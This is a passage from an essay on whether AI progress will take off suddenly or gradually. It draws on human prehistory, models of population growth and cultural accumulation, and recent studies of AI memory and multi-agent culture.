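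Ngo also doubts that AI developers will find every easy improvement. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made animals such as chimpanzees much better at culture, and a 30 percent chance that developers will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI. A commenter pointed out that Christiano's argument seems to depend on both. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent, so Ngo should have become much more confident in a sudden takeoff. Ngo replied that he was not sure these were the right questions and changed his mind only slightly.

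Rohin Shah thought the question about developers missed the point. He compared evolution to a physics student who later takes up abstract algebra. Years of physics help the student learn algebra unusually fast, so a graph of their algebra skill shows a sudden jump, but only because they had been working on something else. Shah argued that what matters is whether developers judge their systems by usefulness, since even clumsy developers who did so would make fairly continuous progress. Ngo worried that researchers might spend years looking in the wrong direction while an overhang built up. Shah's answer is convincing for changes that immediately improve a product's performance, but less convincing for ideas that need several years of work before they help at all, such as early aeroplanes, which were useless for crossing the Atlantic.

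During the lag, hunters and toolmakers were certainly deliberately seeking better technology, even if natural selection was not, and people still took most of 300,000 years to reach farming. This suggests that searching for an improvement does not produce it quickly when people lack the knowledge it depends on.

AI Impacts was not convinced by the argument from human evolution but considered the question open. It wanted to know whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of ability, and whether evolution could have been selecting for those measures. An experiment that *Book Review* describes gives a partial answer. Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested toddlers and two species of ape on a range of problems. All three groups did about equally well on memory, logic and spatial reasoning, but the toddlers were far better at learning from another person.

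Toddlers have years of development ahead of them, so adults would probably do better than apes on many of the other problems too. Still, the result suggests the ability to learn from others comes early and sets humans apart. Developers have trained language models on human writing from the start, so they are unlikely to have overlooked this ability the way Christiano thinks evolution did.

### Intelligence held in civilisation

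Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, applied similar ideas to AI in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI. Chollet's summary of the essay, quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. Chollet argues that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation, and that the environment, not the brain, limits it at present. If so, improving the brain alone would achieve little.

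Yudkowsky replied the following month in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation he co-founded. One dispute was over whether general intelligence exists. Chollet cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world has patterns, so it contains only some of those problems.

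He illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. One program always predicts heads with a probability of 0.73. It does perfectly if that happens to be the coin's true bias, and badly with most other coins. A more general program uses Laplace's rule, which learns from M heads and N tails:

probability of heads on the next toss = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives 151 ÷ 227, or about two thirds. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it gets close to the right answer for a coin with any bias. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin kept repeating one head followed by two tails. This matters for accumulation because a better learner can discover some of what a weaker one has to inherit. Somebody has to give the first program the figure 0.73, while Laplace's rule works it out from experience.

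Chollet also pointed to children who grow up without human company and never acquire normal language or behaviour. MIRI compares them to people who grow up without light. The part of their brain that handles vision develops poorly, but that doesn't mean all the information needed for seeing comes from outside. Light was always present as the brain evolved, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without it. Children have likewise always grown up among people. Their dependence on culture is evidence about how human brains develop, but it is little evidence about whether an engineer could build a mind that needed less help.

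Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports Chollet's view better than his own. Someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew the relevant law of gases. Yudkowsky treats this as a smaller version of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017. The difference comes from five centuries of accumulated knowledge, much as Henrich would expect.

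The exchange about the board game Go is the best test of whether accumulation has to be slow. Human players learn from strong opponents and a large record of past games, and even a very talented person inventing the game's strategy alone would lose to a professional. The first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, also started from records of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and far surpassed human players. MIRI adds that human civilisation also taught itself, since it had no one else to learn from.

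AlphaGo Zero still had to accumulate knowledge. It played about 4.9 million games in those three days, and each improvement built on earlier ones. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Henrich and Chollet have good evidence that a human brain achieves little without such a stock of knowledge, but how long the stock takes to build is a separate question. In Go, the time fell from centuries to days once the learner could play quickly and see at once who had won. An early Mexican cook testing ways to prepare maize would have waited months for each result, and might never have connected an illness with the recipe.

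## Do the two readings predict different speeds?

People who read the lag as an overhang usually expect a sudden AI takeoff, while those who read it as slow accumulation usually expect a gradual one. Simple models don't support this pairing. An overhang can be released slowly if the conditions for its release develop slowly. Accumulating knowledge can stay almost flat for hundreds of thousands of years and then rise steeply, even if brains and climate never change.

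### Lifting a limit

The simplest model of an overhang has one line:

output = the smaller of capacity and the limiting condition

Suppose people have a capacity of 100, but poor conditions hold their output to 1. If conditions improve overnight, output jumps to 100 overnight. If conditions improve by 1 percent a year, output grows at the same rate and takes about 460 years to reach 100. The overhang is the same size in both cases. It determines how far output can rise, but the speed depends on how fast conditions improve. At the end of the last ice age, the climate improved over several thousand years, with some abrupt swings.

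The extra growth ends when output reaches capacity, so this is a change in level. A lasting change in the growth rate requires output to add to capacity.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes how the first nuclear reactor went through both kinds of change in one afternoon. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started it by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While k was below 1, every pull made the neutron count rise and then level off. The last pull was much like the others, but it raised k past 1, to 1.0006, and the count then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

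Human population growth since the ice age has not levelled off in the way the one-line model implies. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) estimates that the population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC. Annual growth averaged 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, 0.073 percent from then until 1600, and about 2 percent in the 1960s. A better climate could have started the acceleration, but it can't explain why it continued for ten thousand years.

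### Accumulation that feeds on itself

Kremer explains the acceleration with a loop between people and technology. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, and the population grows until income per person is back at the level where numbers hold steady. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. Because any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Put together, these assumptions make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size:

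growth rate of population = c × population

Here c depends on how inventive each person is and on how much output depends on land. With ordinary exponential growth the percentage stays the same, but here it rises as the population does. If we measure technology, A, by the number of people it can feed, the result is a hyperbola:

A(t) = A₀ ÷ (1 − t/T)

A₀ is the starting level, t is the number of years since the start, and T is the year in which the formula reaches infinity. Suppose that T is 300,000 years and A₀ is 1. The level of technology reaches 2 only in year 150,000, halfway through. It reaches 10 in year 270,000, 100 in year 297,000 and 1,000 in year 299,700. The same rule applies throughout, with no change in people's brains or in outside conditions. On a graph of the whole period, the line looks flat until close to the end and then almost vertical. Accumulation alone can therefore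 produce a very long lag followed by a very sudden takeoff.

We can test the rule against Kremer's population figures. If it holds, c should be the same in every period.

| Period | Population, start to end (millions) | c (percent growth a year per billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000–10,000 BC | 1 to 4 | 0.26 |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 1.0 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 4.5 |
| 1000–200 BC | 50 to 150 | 1.7 |
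| 200 BC–AD 1000 | 150 to 265 | 0.24 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.28 |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.41 |
| 1800–1960 | 900 to 3,019 | 0.49 |

For the whole of the lag and for the last two thousand years, c stays between about 0.2 and 0.5, even though the population grew some 3,000-fold from start to end. That is remarkably steady for such a crude model. While farming was spreading, c was far higher, peaking at more than ten times its usual value before falling back. This looks like a level change on top of a hyperbola, in which farming and what came with it raised the population to a new level over several thousand years, and growth then followed the old rule again.

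The burst greatly affects the timing. On a hyperbola, the time left before the explosion is inversely proportional to the current population, so a one-time doubling of the population halves the wait. With 4 million people in 10,000 BC and c still at 0.26, the explosion would have been nearly 100,000 years away. If there were 10 million people by then, as some researchers estimate, it would still have been more than 30,000 years away. Although an overhang can't explain the later acceleration, smooth accumulation at the old pace would have produced industry only long after the eighteenth century.

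But the early figures are rough. Most of those for dates after 10,000 BC come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who seem to have assumed that population rises after a great invention such as farming and then levels off. The burst may partly reflect that assumption. The ecologist Edward Deevey's older estimates show a burst of about the same size, but between 8000 and 4000 BC. Kremer also found signs of a break before 200 BC, and suggested that continued biological evolution and the settlement of new land might explain it.

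### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test uses the end of the ice age as a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, and more land supports more people, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions.

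By 1500, larger regions generally had denser populations. The Old World had about 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Estimates for Tasmania range from 0.018 to 0.074, and Flinders Island was empty because its last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Technology was most advanced in the Old World, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

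This is hard to explain if people already had the full ability to develop technology and only needed a better climate. People in all these regions had similar brains, and the ice age ended for all of them. But the regions differed in other ways too. People had reached the Americas fairly late, more than half of Australia is desert, and the Old World had more large animals suitable for herding. Kremer's model also predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. A version set to match the Old World gives the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimated density. The comparison is good evidence that isolation and small populations slow technology down, but it can't show by how much.

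### Keeping and losing skills

Tasmania is also the main example in Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, where the question is how a group can lose skills it once had. This is the equation behind the argument, mentioned earlier, that large groups hold on to difficult skills better than small ones. If all N learners in a group copy its most skilled member, their copies typically fall short by an amount a and vary by an amount b. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by:

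change in average skill = −a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss through poor copying, and the second is the gain from having more people to choose from. The two balance at a critical number of learners:

critical N = exp(a/b − 0.577)

The critical number of learners is about 1,670 for a hard skill with a/b = 8 and about 616 for an easier one with a/b = 7. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 relevant learners when Europeans arrived, out of about 4,000 people. If b is 1, a group with 800 learners gets worse at the hard skill by 0.74 units per generation and better at the easier one by 0.26.

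The Tasmanian record fits this pattern. People's stone tools improved slightly during their isolation, while bone tools disappeared and people probably stopped making fitted winter clothes. Their whole toolkit came to only about two dozen items, whereas people across the strait in Australia had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich answers the suggestion that a harsh climate made such tools useless by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. It is colder than Tasmania, yet its foragers used bows, nets, barbed harpoons and sewn clothing. (Archaeologists still disagree about how closely toolkits follow population elsewhere.)

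A group that grows past the critical number starts to gain skill instead of losing it, but its skill does not jump. Growing from 1,600 to 1,700 learners takes a group from slowly losing the hard skill to slowly gaining it, at less than 0.02 units per generation. Even well above the threshold, adding learners has a weak effect, because the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of N. Losses can also be slow. Rocky Cape in Tasmania had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, although the sea had separated Tasmania from Australia at least 10,000 years ago.

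If a large enough population allowed takeoff to begin, we shouldn't expect a jump when the population reached that size. Someone living through the change would hardly have noticed it at first, but small gains in each generation would add up to a large one over hundreds of generations. If better skills also feed more people, as Kremer assumes, the gains would grow over time.

### Combinations and lucky leaps

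The loop can also work without population. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop between the goods people already have and those they can make from them. People modify one good or combine up to four, and each attempt has a fixed small chance of producing something worth keeping. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four, while 100 goods can form 4,950 pairs and more than 3.9 million groups of four. The number of goods therefore grows very slowly at first and then explodes.

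Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, such as a new religion or better laws, and that it happened in England largely by accident. Their model matches world output since the year 1 fairly well, but only after they choose values for nine parameters and take population from the historical record. Many other models with a long flat stretch and a steep end could also be made to fit. Their result supports the claim that a takeoff could happen without a special cause more than the claim that this one did.

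Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) calculated how long the explosion takes when chance plays a part, in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*. In their example, a society starts with 10 items, and any group of i items produces a new one at a rate of 0.01 to the power i per step. The expected time to the explosion is about 242 steps, give or take 12. By their formula, about 195 of those steps pass before the society has 100 items. Getting from 100 to 500 takes another 46, and the rest takes less than one. If items can also disappear, every run ends in either an explosion or the loss of all items, so a plateau can be long but not permanent.

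No real society will ever own infinitely many things. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that in a similar model, the infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. When growth is calculated in separate steps instead, it speeds up enormously but never becomes infinite.

These models have smooth averages, but the archaeological record has pauses and bursts. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, produced both patterns from one model by separating different kinds of invention. A "lucky leap", such as the first fishing net, is rare and doesn't depend on the tools people already have. Once it exists, people soon add weights to sink the net, make similar nets for catching animals on land, and combine nets with other tools. If leaps are rare and the follow-up inventions are quick, the number of tools rises in bursts, with a pause before each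 new leap. If most new tools come from combining existing ones and no tools are lost, the number grows exponentially.

A year later, *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016), by the same researchers, let some leaps change the conditions for invention. In this model, a population of fixed size eventually reaches the balance between invention and loss described earlier. Without combinations, the number of tools at that point is proportional to the square of the population and inversely proportional to the rate of loss. An invention that lets the land feed 40 percent more people therefore nearly doubles the number of tools. Writing, for example, would double it if it halved the rate at which people forget things. Each such invention brings a burst of new tools and then a new plateau.

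This looks just like a released overhang, but the release comes from within the culture. The bump in population as farming spread could be an example, whether or not climate had delayed the first farms. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations that exchange migrants, and finds that closer contact between groups could have a similar effect. A burst after a long pause is therefore weak evidence for an outside cause. Kolodny and colleagues note that explanations based on climate or changes in the brain usually assume that people already had as many tools as they could maintain and were stuck there, but they might just as well have been waiting for a lucky leap.

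### Which clock?

All these models measure time in years, generations or abstract steps. To predict how fast AI would repeat the human pattern, someone has to decide what one of these units corresponds to in AI, and the predicted speed depends almost entirely on that choice.

In the discussion of Matthew Barnett's argument, the commenter who counted from the origin of life scaled 3.77 billion years to 65 years of AI research. At that scale, the two million years since *Homo erectus* appeared become about 12.6 days (the commenter wrote just under twelve). The last 12,000 years become less than two hours, so AI would get from its equivalent of the first farm to something far beyond industry in that time.

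Counting generations gives a very different answer. At 25 years each, about 470 human generations passed between the first farms and the first factories. If every new AI model counts as a generation and a developer releases one every six months, 470 generations take 235 years. The table applies these two clocks, and a third based on the history of animal intelligence, to the lag and the period that followed it.

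| Clock | The lag before farming (288,000 years) | Farming to industry (11,750 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.77 billion years of life = 65 years of AI research | 1.8 days | under 2 hours |
| 500 million years of animal intelligence = 65 years of AI research | 14 days | 13 hours |
| One human generation = one AI model every six months | 5,760 years | 235 years |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a million, and we can't tell from the human record which to use. They share only the ratio between the two columns, about 25 to 1, because each clock rescales all of history by a single factor. The ratio might be useful to a forecaster who knew when AI's own lag started, but people disagree about when that was.

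Even the ratio depends on measuring human history in calendar years. In Kremer's model, technological progress depends on the number of people alive multiplied by the time they live. By his population figures, people lived about 590 billion years in total between 300,000 BC and 10,000 BC, and about 750 billion between 10,000 BC and 1800. Measured in years of human life, the lag was shorter than the period from farming to industry. The small population therefore explains much of the lag, but not all of it, because the population grew about three times faster per year of life in the later period.

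This clock has the advantage of being tied to a cause. For AI, the equivalent might be the computing power that developers use for research, or the number of experiments they run. Either clock would speed up or slow down relative to the calendar.

Fermi's reactor shows how much the length of each round of growth matters, even when everything else is the same. Each round of its chain reaction multiplied the neutrons by a factor, k, of 1.0006. They doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that came out late. According to Yudkowsky, if the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

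Cultural accumulation can also be fast. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied 14 years of contests in which entrants could copy and change one another's programs. Scores improved mainly through small changes to the best program so far, with sixteen successful tweaks for every successful leap. People also improved stone tools through borrowing, tweaking and an occasional leap, but that took millennia, and the programmers needed only days. So even if AI progress comes through accumulation, with each step depending on the one before, the steps could be very quick.

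A commenter on *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* doubted that "continuous" describes anything real, because the jump from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant on an evolutionary timescale, while every physical process is smooth up close. The post's author replied that the useful question is whether AI continues an existing trend or breaks with it. That is a better question, but answering it doesn't tell us how a takeoff would feel to people living through it, because if the trend is a hyperbola, AI could follow it and still transform the economy within a year.

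### How far to trust the curves

Hyperbolic curves fit world population data very closely, but the close fit is little help in deciding which curve is right, and even less in working out how population grew in the Pleistocene. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple hyperbola accounts for 99.91 percent of the variation in world population between the years 1 and 1973. Most of that variation comes from the last two centuries, so a curve that fits those centuries will score well however poorly it fits earlier ones. A second, differently shaped hyperbola scores 99.63 percent on the same data.

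The data sets are not independent either. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces where the long-run figures come from. The economist Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all dates before 1500. The economist Brad De Long estimated world output back to a million years BC by combining Kremer's population figures with Maddison's income estimates. Because the output estimates are partly built from population figures, a hyperbola that fits both series is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

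Researchers also disagree about whether the curve has any breaks. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) finds no takeoff in world output, even during the Industrial Revolution, and treats the whole rise as a single hyperbola, with slow growth for a long time. Kremer found no clear break at 1800 in his full data, but did find one when he left out the years after 1960. With so few data points, the result can depend on the end date.

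Finally, the curve no longer fits. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the population hyperbola and calculated, perhaps jokingly, that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the growth rate peaked within about a decade, well before it reached the pace their curve required, and has since fallen below 1 percent a year. According to the 2015 analysis, world output left its own hyperbola around 1955 and has grown roughly exponentially since. Kremer's explanation is that people eventually become rich enough to choose smaller families. This breaks the loop, because better technology no longer leads to more inventors.

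That leaves open whether something else could restore the feedback loop in the case of AI. It also shows that a hyperbola can fit 300,000 years of growth reasonably well and still predict the next fifty years poorly.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Since we can't use speed to tell the two readings apart, we need evidence about causes. The most direct test would be to supply the missing input while keeping everything else the same. The learner should do much better almost at once if an overhang exists, but improve only a little if knowledge still has to accumulate. Nobody can give a Pleistocene band a stable climate, but AI researchers can run a version of this test by giving an old model a better prompt or a new tool without changing its weights. A large gain would show that the ability was latent. If the gain comes only after more training, the ability was probably missing.

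The two readings also predict different patterns before the takeoff. If an outside limit held people back, they should have been at that limit, and new skills should have appeared but not lasted. Under the kind of accumulation Kremer describes, skills and population should have grown slowly throughout. The African record shows a good deal of the first pattern, and the fourfold rise in population during the lag is an example of the second, if the estimates are right.

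Growth that draws on a fixed stock should also slow as the stock runs out, whereas accumulation with feedback should keep speeding up. Human history shows both patterns. The population grew unusually fast for its size while farming spread, and that extra speed later disappeared, but the percentage growth rate kept rising, with some interruptions, until the 1960s. A forecaster would have to follow AI progress for some time after a jump, because a one-time gain and a lasting increase in the growth rate can look identical for the first few months.

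Comparing separate groups offers another check. A common outside condition should release all of them at about the same time, whatever their size. If accumulation sets the pace, larger and better connected groups should advance first. Farming began in several distant regions, all within the Holocene, which fits a common release, but those regions had very different technologies in 1500, which fits accumulation. AI companies are a poor test because they read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. If they all made a jump soon after the same new chip or published method appeared, a release would be the more likely explanation, but they might also have copied whichever company was first.

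## Would the limits on early humans apply to AI?

The speed of a takeoff depends largely on how long each round of progress takes. In prehistory a round could take a generation, because people had to grow up and learn from their elders before they could improve on anything. An AI might avoid these delays.

Replying to Matthew Barnett's argument in 2021, one commenter accepted that slow accumulation had held humans back, but thought the reasons were mostly biological. People become less adaptable with age, need sleep, and think far more slowly than physics allows. Because they die, they have to specialise. They can't run several copies of themselves, and the first people to industrialise had no earlier industrial society to observe. The commenter argued that an AGI would escape these limits, or could do inside a single mind what humans needed a whole civilisation to do.

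### The old limits

The commenter's list is convincing about brains, but some of the limits come back in a weaker form.

| Limit on early humans | Does AI have it? | Effect on the speed of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Death, and relearning from nothing | Not for a trained model, but often for what a model learns in use | Faster |
| Teaching that loses knowledge | Not when people copy a whole model, but yes when models teach one another through text | Faster |
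| Small, scattered populations | In a weaker form, because copies need computers and resemble one another | Faster, but by less than the number of copies suggests |
| No writing | No | Faster |
| Harsh climate and scarce energy | AI needs chips and electricity instead | Slower when these run short |
| No earlier civilisation to learn from | No | Faster, at least until AI catches up with people |
| Nobody steering towards technology | No | Steadier, and probably faster |

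Human expertise takes a long time to build and doesn't last. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Joseph Henrich* (2025), Henrich said that men in hunting societies are fittest in their early twenties, but that the best hunters are 36 to 40. At 18, a hunter doesn't yet bring home enough food for himself. A band therefore spends about two decades raising each hunter, benefits from his hunting for a few more, and then has to start again with a child. By contrast, developers can run a finished AI model immediately on as many computers as they have.

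Running many copies of an AI may help less than it seems. In Henrich's equation for Tasmania, the gain from having more people to learn from is b × (0.577 + ln N), where N is the number of learners and b is how much their results vary. The part in brackets is 7.3 for Tasmania's 800 learners and 21.1 for a population a million times larger, which is less than three times as much. If the learners in the larger population were so alike that b fell to a third, the extra learners would bring no benefit. Population matters much more in Kremer's model, but a thousand copies of one AI working on the same problem may still keep having the same idea.

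Energy supply is AI's closest equivalent to the climate that limited early humans. A shortage of electricity or chips limits how many copies of an AI can run, much as a poor harvest limited a human population. But foragers could do nothing about the ice age, whereas companies can build power stations and chip factories within years, or make their programs more efficient.

Early hunters tried to make better tools, but they could not improve their own brains. AI developers can work on an AI system and its tools at the same time, and they start with a large store of human knowledge.

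### New limits

Computing power limits AI in a way that has no exact human counterpart. Copying a model takes almost no resources, but running the copy takes computing power that researchers could otherwise use to test ideas for better models. Running more AI workers can therefore leave less computing power for experiments.

Some experiments also take a long time however clever the experimenter is, such as finding out what a drug does to patients over ten years. Skill still helps, because a good researcher learns more from each test than a poor one. Steven Byrnes adds that the necessary data is often already in published papers but nobody has analysed it properly, which he says happens all the time in his own neuroscience research. An AI could also run many experiments at once, but that wouldn't shorten any single one.

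Human review adds a further delay. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that every update to a model's weights (its learned numbers) requires new evaluations and safety checks, so many organisations rarely update the models they use. Custom may have slowed early humans in a similar way. Henrich described a study in which researchers asked bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, what would happen if they used a different wood. The bow-makers didn't know, because they had only ever made bows the way they had learned. Henrich noted that most changes to a good technique make it worse, so sticking to custom is usually sensible even though it prevents some discoveries.

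The new limits all favour a slower takeoff, while most differences in the table favour a faster one. How they balance depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of time that goes into steps it can't speed up and on how much faster it makes everything else. If experiments and review take up 20 percent of the original time and AI does the rest of the work 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 4.8 times faster. If they take up 1 percent, it becomes about 50 times faster. Research on software, where a test may take minutes, could therefore speed up far more than research on crops or medicines.

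### Generating, selecting and accumulating

The last new limit is that models forget what they learn in use. Byrnes made this part of a broader account in January 2025. In his view, humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains because they could generate ideas, select the ones that worked or made sense, and keep building on those without end. Nobody outside humanity gave them bigger brains or new lessons. Language models had also improved quickly, but only because people kept supplying larger networks, new data and better training methods.

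Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who lock themselves in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new information. AI can improve in a similar way where the rules of a game or a proof checker determine which attempts succeed. But human mathematicians built their subject without such checks, by judging whether an idea was plausible and fitted with what they already knew. Byrnes calls this discernment, and argues that it improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. It matters most in fields without a quick test, such as law and economics.

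Byrnes anticipates the objection that people have made little progress in exactly those fields, so human discernment can't be worth much. He sees some truth in it but thinks it goes too far. The objection may apply quite well to prehistory, when people often kept useful recipes without knowing why they worked. Henrich said in the interview that copying successful people can pick out even small advantages, but might take a thousand years to do so. If early humans selected ideas mainly this way, poor discernment was one reason for the lag, and an AI with better discernment would have less need to wait for results.

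Byrnes thought that the models publicly available when he wrote did not have the full combination to any significant degree. They could produce ideas and often judge them sensibly, but they could build on the results only within a single conversation or when developers trained them. He also distinguished the missing ability from AI research done by AI. Humans transformed their abilities without breeding cleverer children, which would be the human equivalent of an AI designing a better AI. He expected future AI to gain the full combination, probably more gradually than in a single training run and possibly over a couple of years.

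Byrnes illustrates the danger with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wants people to pass on their genes, so she gives them a brain that can learn, along with drives such as a liking for sweet food and a dislike of injury. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, and then leaves people alone until 2025. When she returns, they are drinking Coca-Cola, taking contraceptives and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. They still have the drives she gave them, but they have built a world in which those drives lead to behaviour she never saw in her tests. Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and has always checked on them after 5,000 generations, but they never surprised her as much. Byrnes worries that an AI that keeps learning on its own could surprise its developers just as much.

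Developers can watch an AI much more closely than Ev watched humans, which Byrnes accepts is an important difference. The story also leaves out the lag. If Ev had come back after 85,000 years, she would have found people still hunting and gathering, with somewhat better tools. They already had the brains that Byrnes credits with all three abilities, so those abilities were not enough for fast progress. An AI that gained those abilities would take off suddenly only if it could generate, test and build on ideas much faster than early humans did.

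### Keeping what a model learns

By 2026, developers had several ways for a model to retain what it learned during use. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a field that once tried mainly to stop models from forgetting old skills when they trained on new ones. Researchers now also have systems store what they learn in a searchable memory or a collection of reusable skills outside the model.

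Tablan and colleagues tested such a memory with 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Two AI models attempted each task four times. After each attempt, a model with memory could write down a short rule and look it up later, but its weights stayed the same. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it when the only feedback it received was whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct actions after each failure. With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent.

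The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the test favoured the system because each task came up again. A model that had received the correct actions could do better just by remembering them. The 1.6-fold gain is more impressive because in that test the model had to work out for itself what to change, although it could also store an approach that happened to succeed.

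The notes also helped other models. When each model read the other's notes without adding to them, Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points and Sonnet's by 7. A group of different models could therefore build shared knowledge even though they can't copy one another's weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to ordinary work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the system helps a team that uses an old computer chip design. It finds out which later bug fixes matter, tests and adapts them, checks security, and writes a notice for customers. A system that fails one assignment can't attempt the rest of that task. Seventeen combinations of model and surrounding software worked through the tasks in a fixed order, keeping their notes from one task to the next. When allowed a second attempt after feedback,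 the best combination, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, completed 47.67 percent of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 tasks.

That score makes the system look weaker than it is. An assignment counts as a pass only if it meets every one of about 27 criteria. A system with a 97 percent chance of meeting each one independently would pass just 44 percent of assignments. The automated marker also disagreed with human markers on about 3 percent of criteria. If those disagreements were spread evenly, more than half of assignments would contain at least one. Opus 5 also didn't clearly do worse as a task went on. It passed 66 percent of the second assignments it reached, then 69, 85 and 70 percent of the third, fourth and fifth, although the tasks in which it got that far were probably easier.

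The larger problem is that nobody ran the same systems with their memory wiped before each task, so the results don't show how much the notes helped. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes the comparison needed. Allowing second attempts raised Opus 5's completion rate by 5.5 percentage points, but also raised the cost of the run from $411 to $721. More practice uses more computing power, even when the model stays the same.

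Byrnes's description of models that can accumulate knowledge only within a conversation or through training is out of date, because models can now keep lessons, revise them and pass them to other models. The part of his claim about open-ended improvement has held up better, because neither test ran long enough to show whether the improvement would continue or soon level off.

### Culture among AI agents

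Researchers have also studied whether groups of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) can build up culture. In an early experiment, *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook (2024) used agents that learn by trial and reward. Each new generation learned from the one before and also explored for itself. With the right balance between the two, a series of generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This worked both when agents learned by changing their weights and when they learned only from what they saw while acting. Replacing the learner can therefore be an advantage in itself, perhaps because a newcomer is less committed to old habits.

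The extent of the improvement is less clear. In *Language and Experience* (2025), simulated learners played ten games over ten generations, with each generation receiving a message from the previous one. Every later generation did better than the first on average, by between 0.44 and 0.57 on the study's scale. At least three quarters of the improvement therefore came with the first message, and the other eight messages added little. In two games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones, at least partly because a message could describe only one of the possible strategies, which discouraged the next learner from trying another. Having a single teacher thus caused some of the losses that small human groups suffer.

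*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) combined all three of Byrnes's ingredients. Several models proposed solutions to reasoning problems, and a solution entered their shared memory only if every model that checked it marked it correct. The models then trained on the stored solutions. Their results improved cumulatively on four sets of problems, and the improvement depended largely on the checking and retraining. This is a working version of the loop, but in a field where good answers are fairly easy to tell from bad ones.

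Groups of AI agents don't always become more cooperative over time. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to one another. In each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those built on GPT-4o became less so, and those built on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable improvement. All had the same opportunity to pass on advice, so the result depended on which model was learning from it.

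The best test of what writing does is *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which agents have to find food and can live for at most 100 steps. Each run began with 20 agents, all using the same language model, and lasted up to 3,000 steps. Agents could have offspring and leave behind texts such as maps, plans and rules for sharing food. In the main version, later agents could read and change these texts, but in another, agents could still write texts that nobody could read afterwards.

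| Average result over five runs | Texts readable | Texts unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| How long the population lasted | 1,671 steps | 2,251 steps |
| Texts written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of texts that were highly original | 0.21 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Complexity score of the texts | 0.68 | 0.60 |
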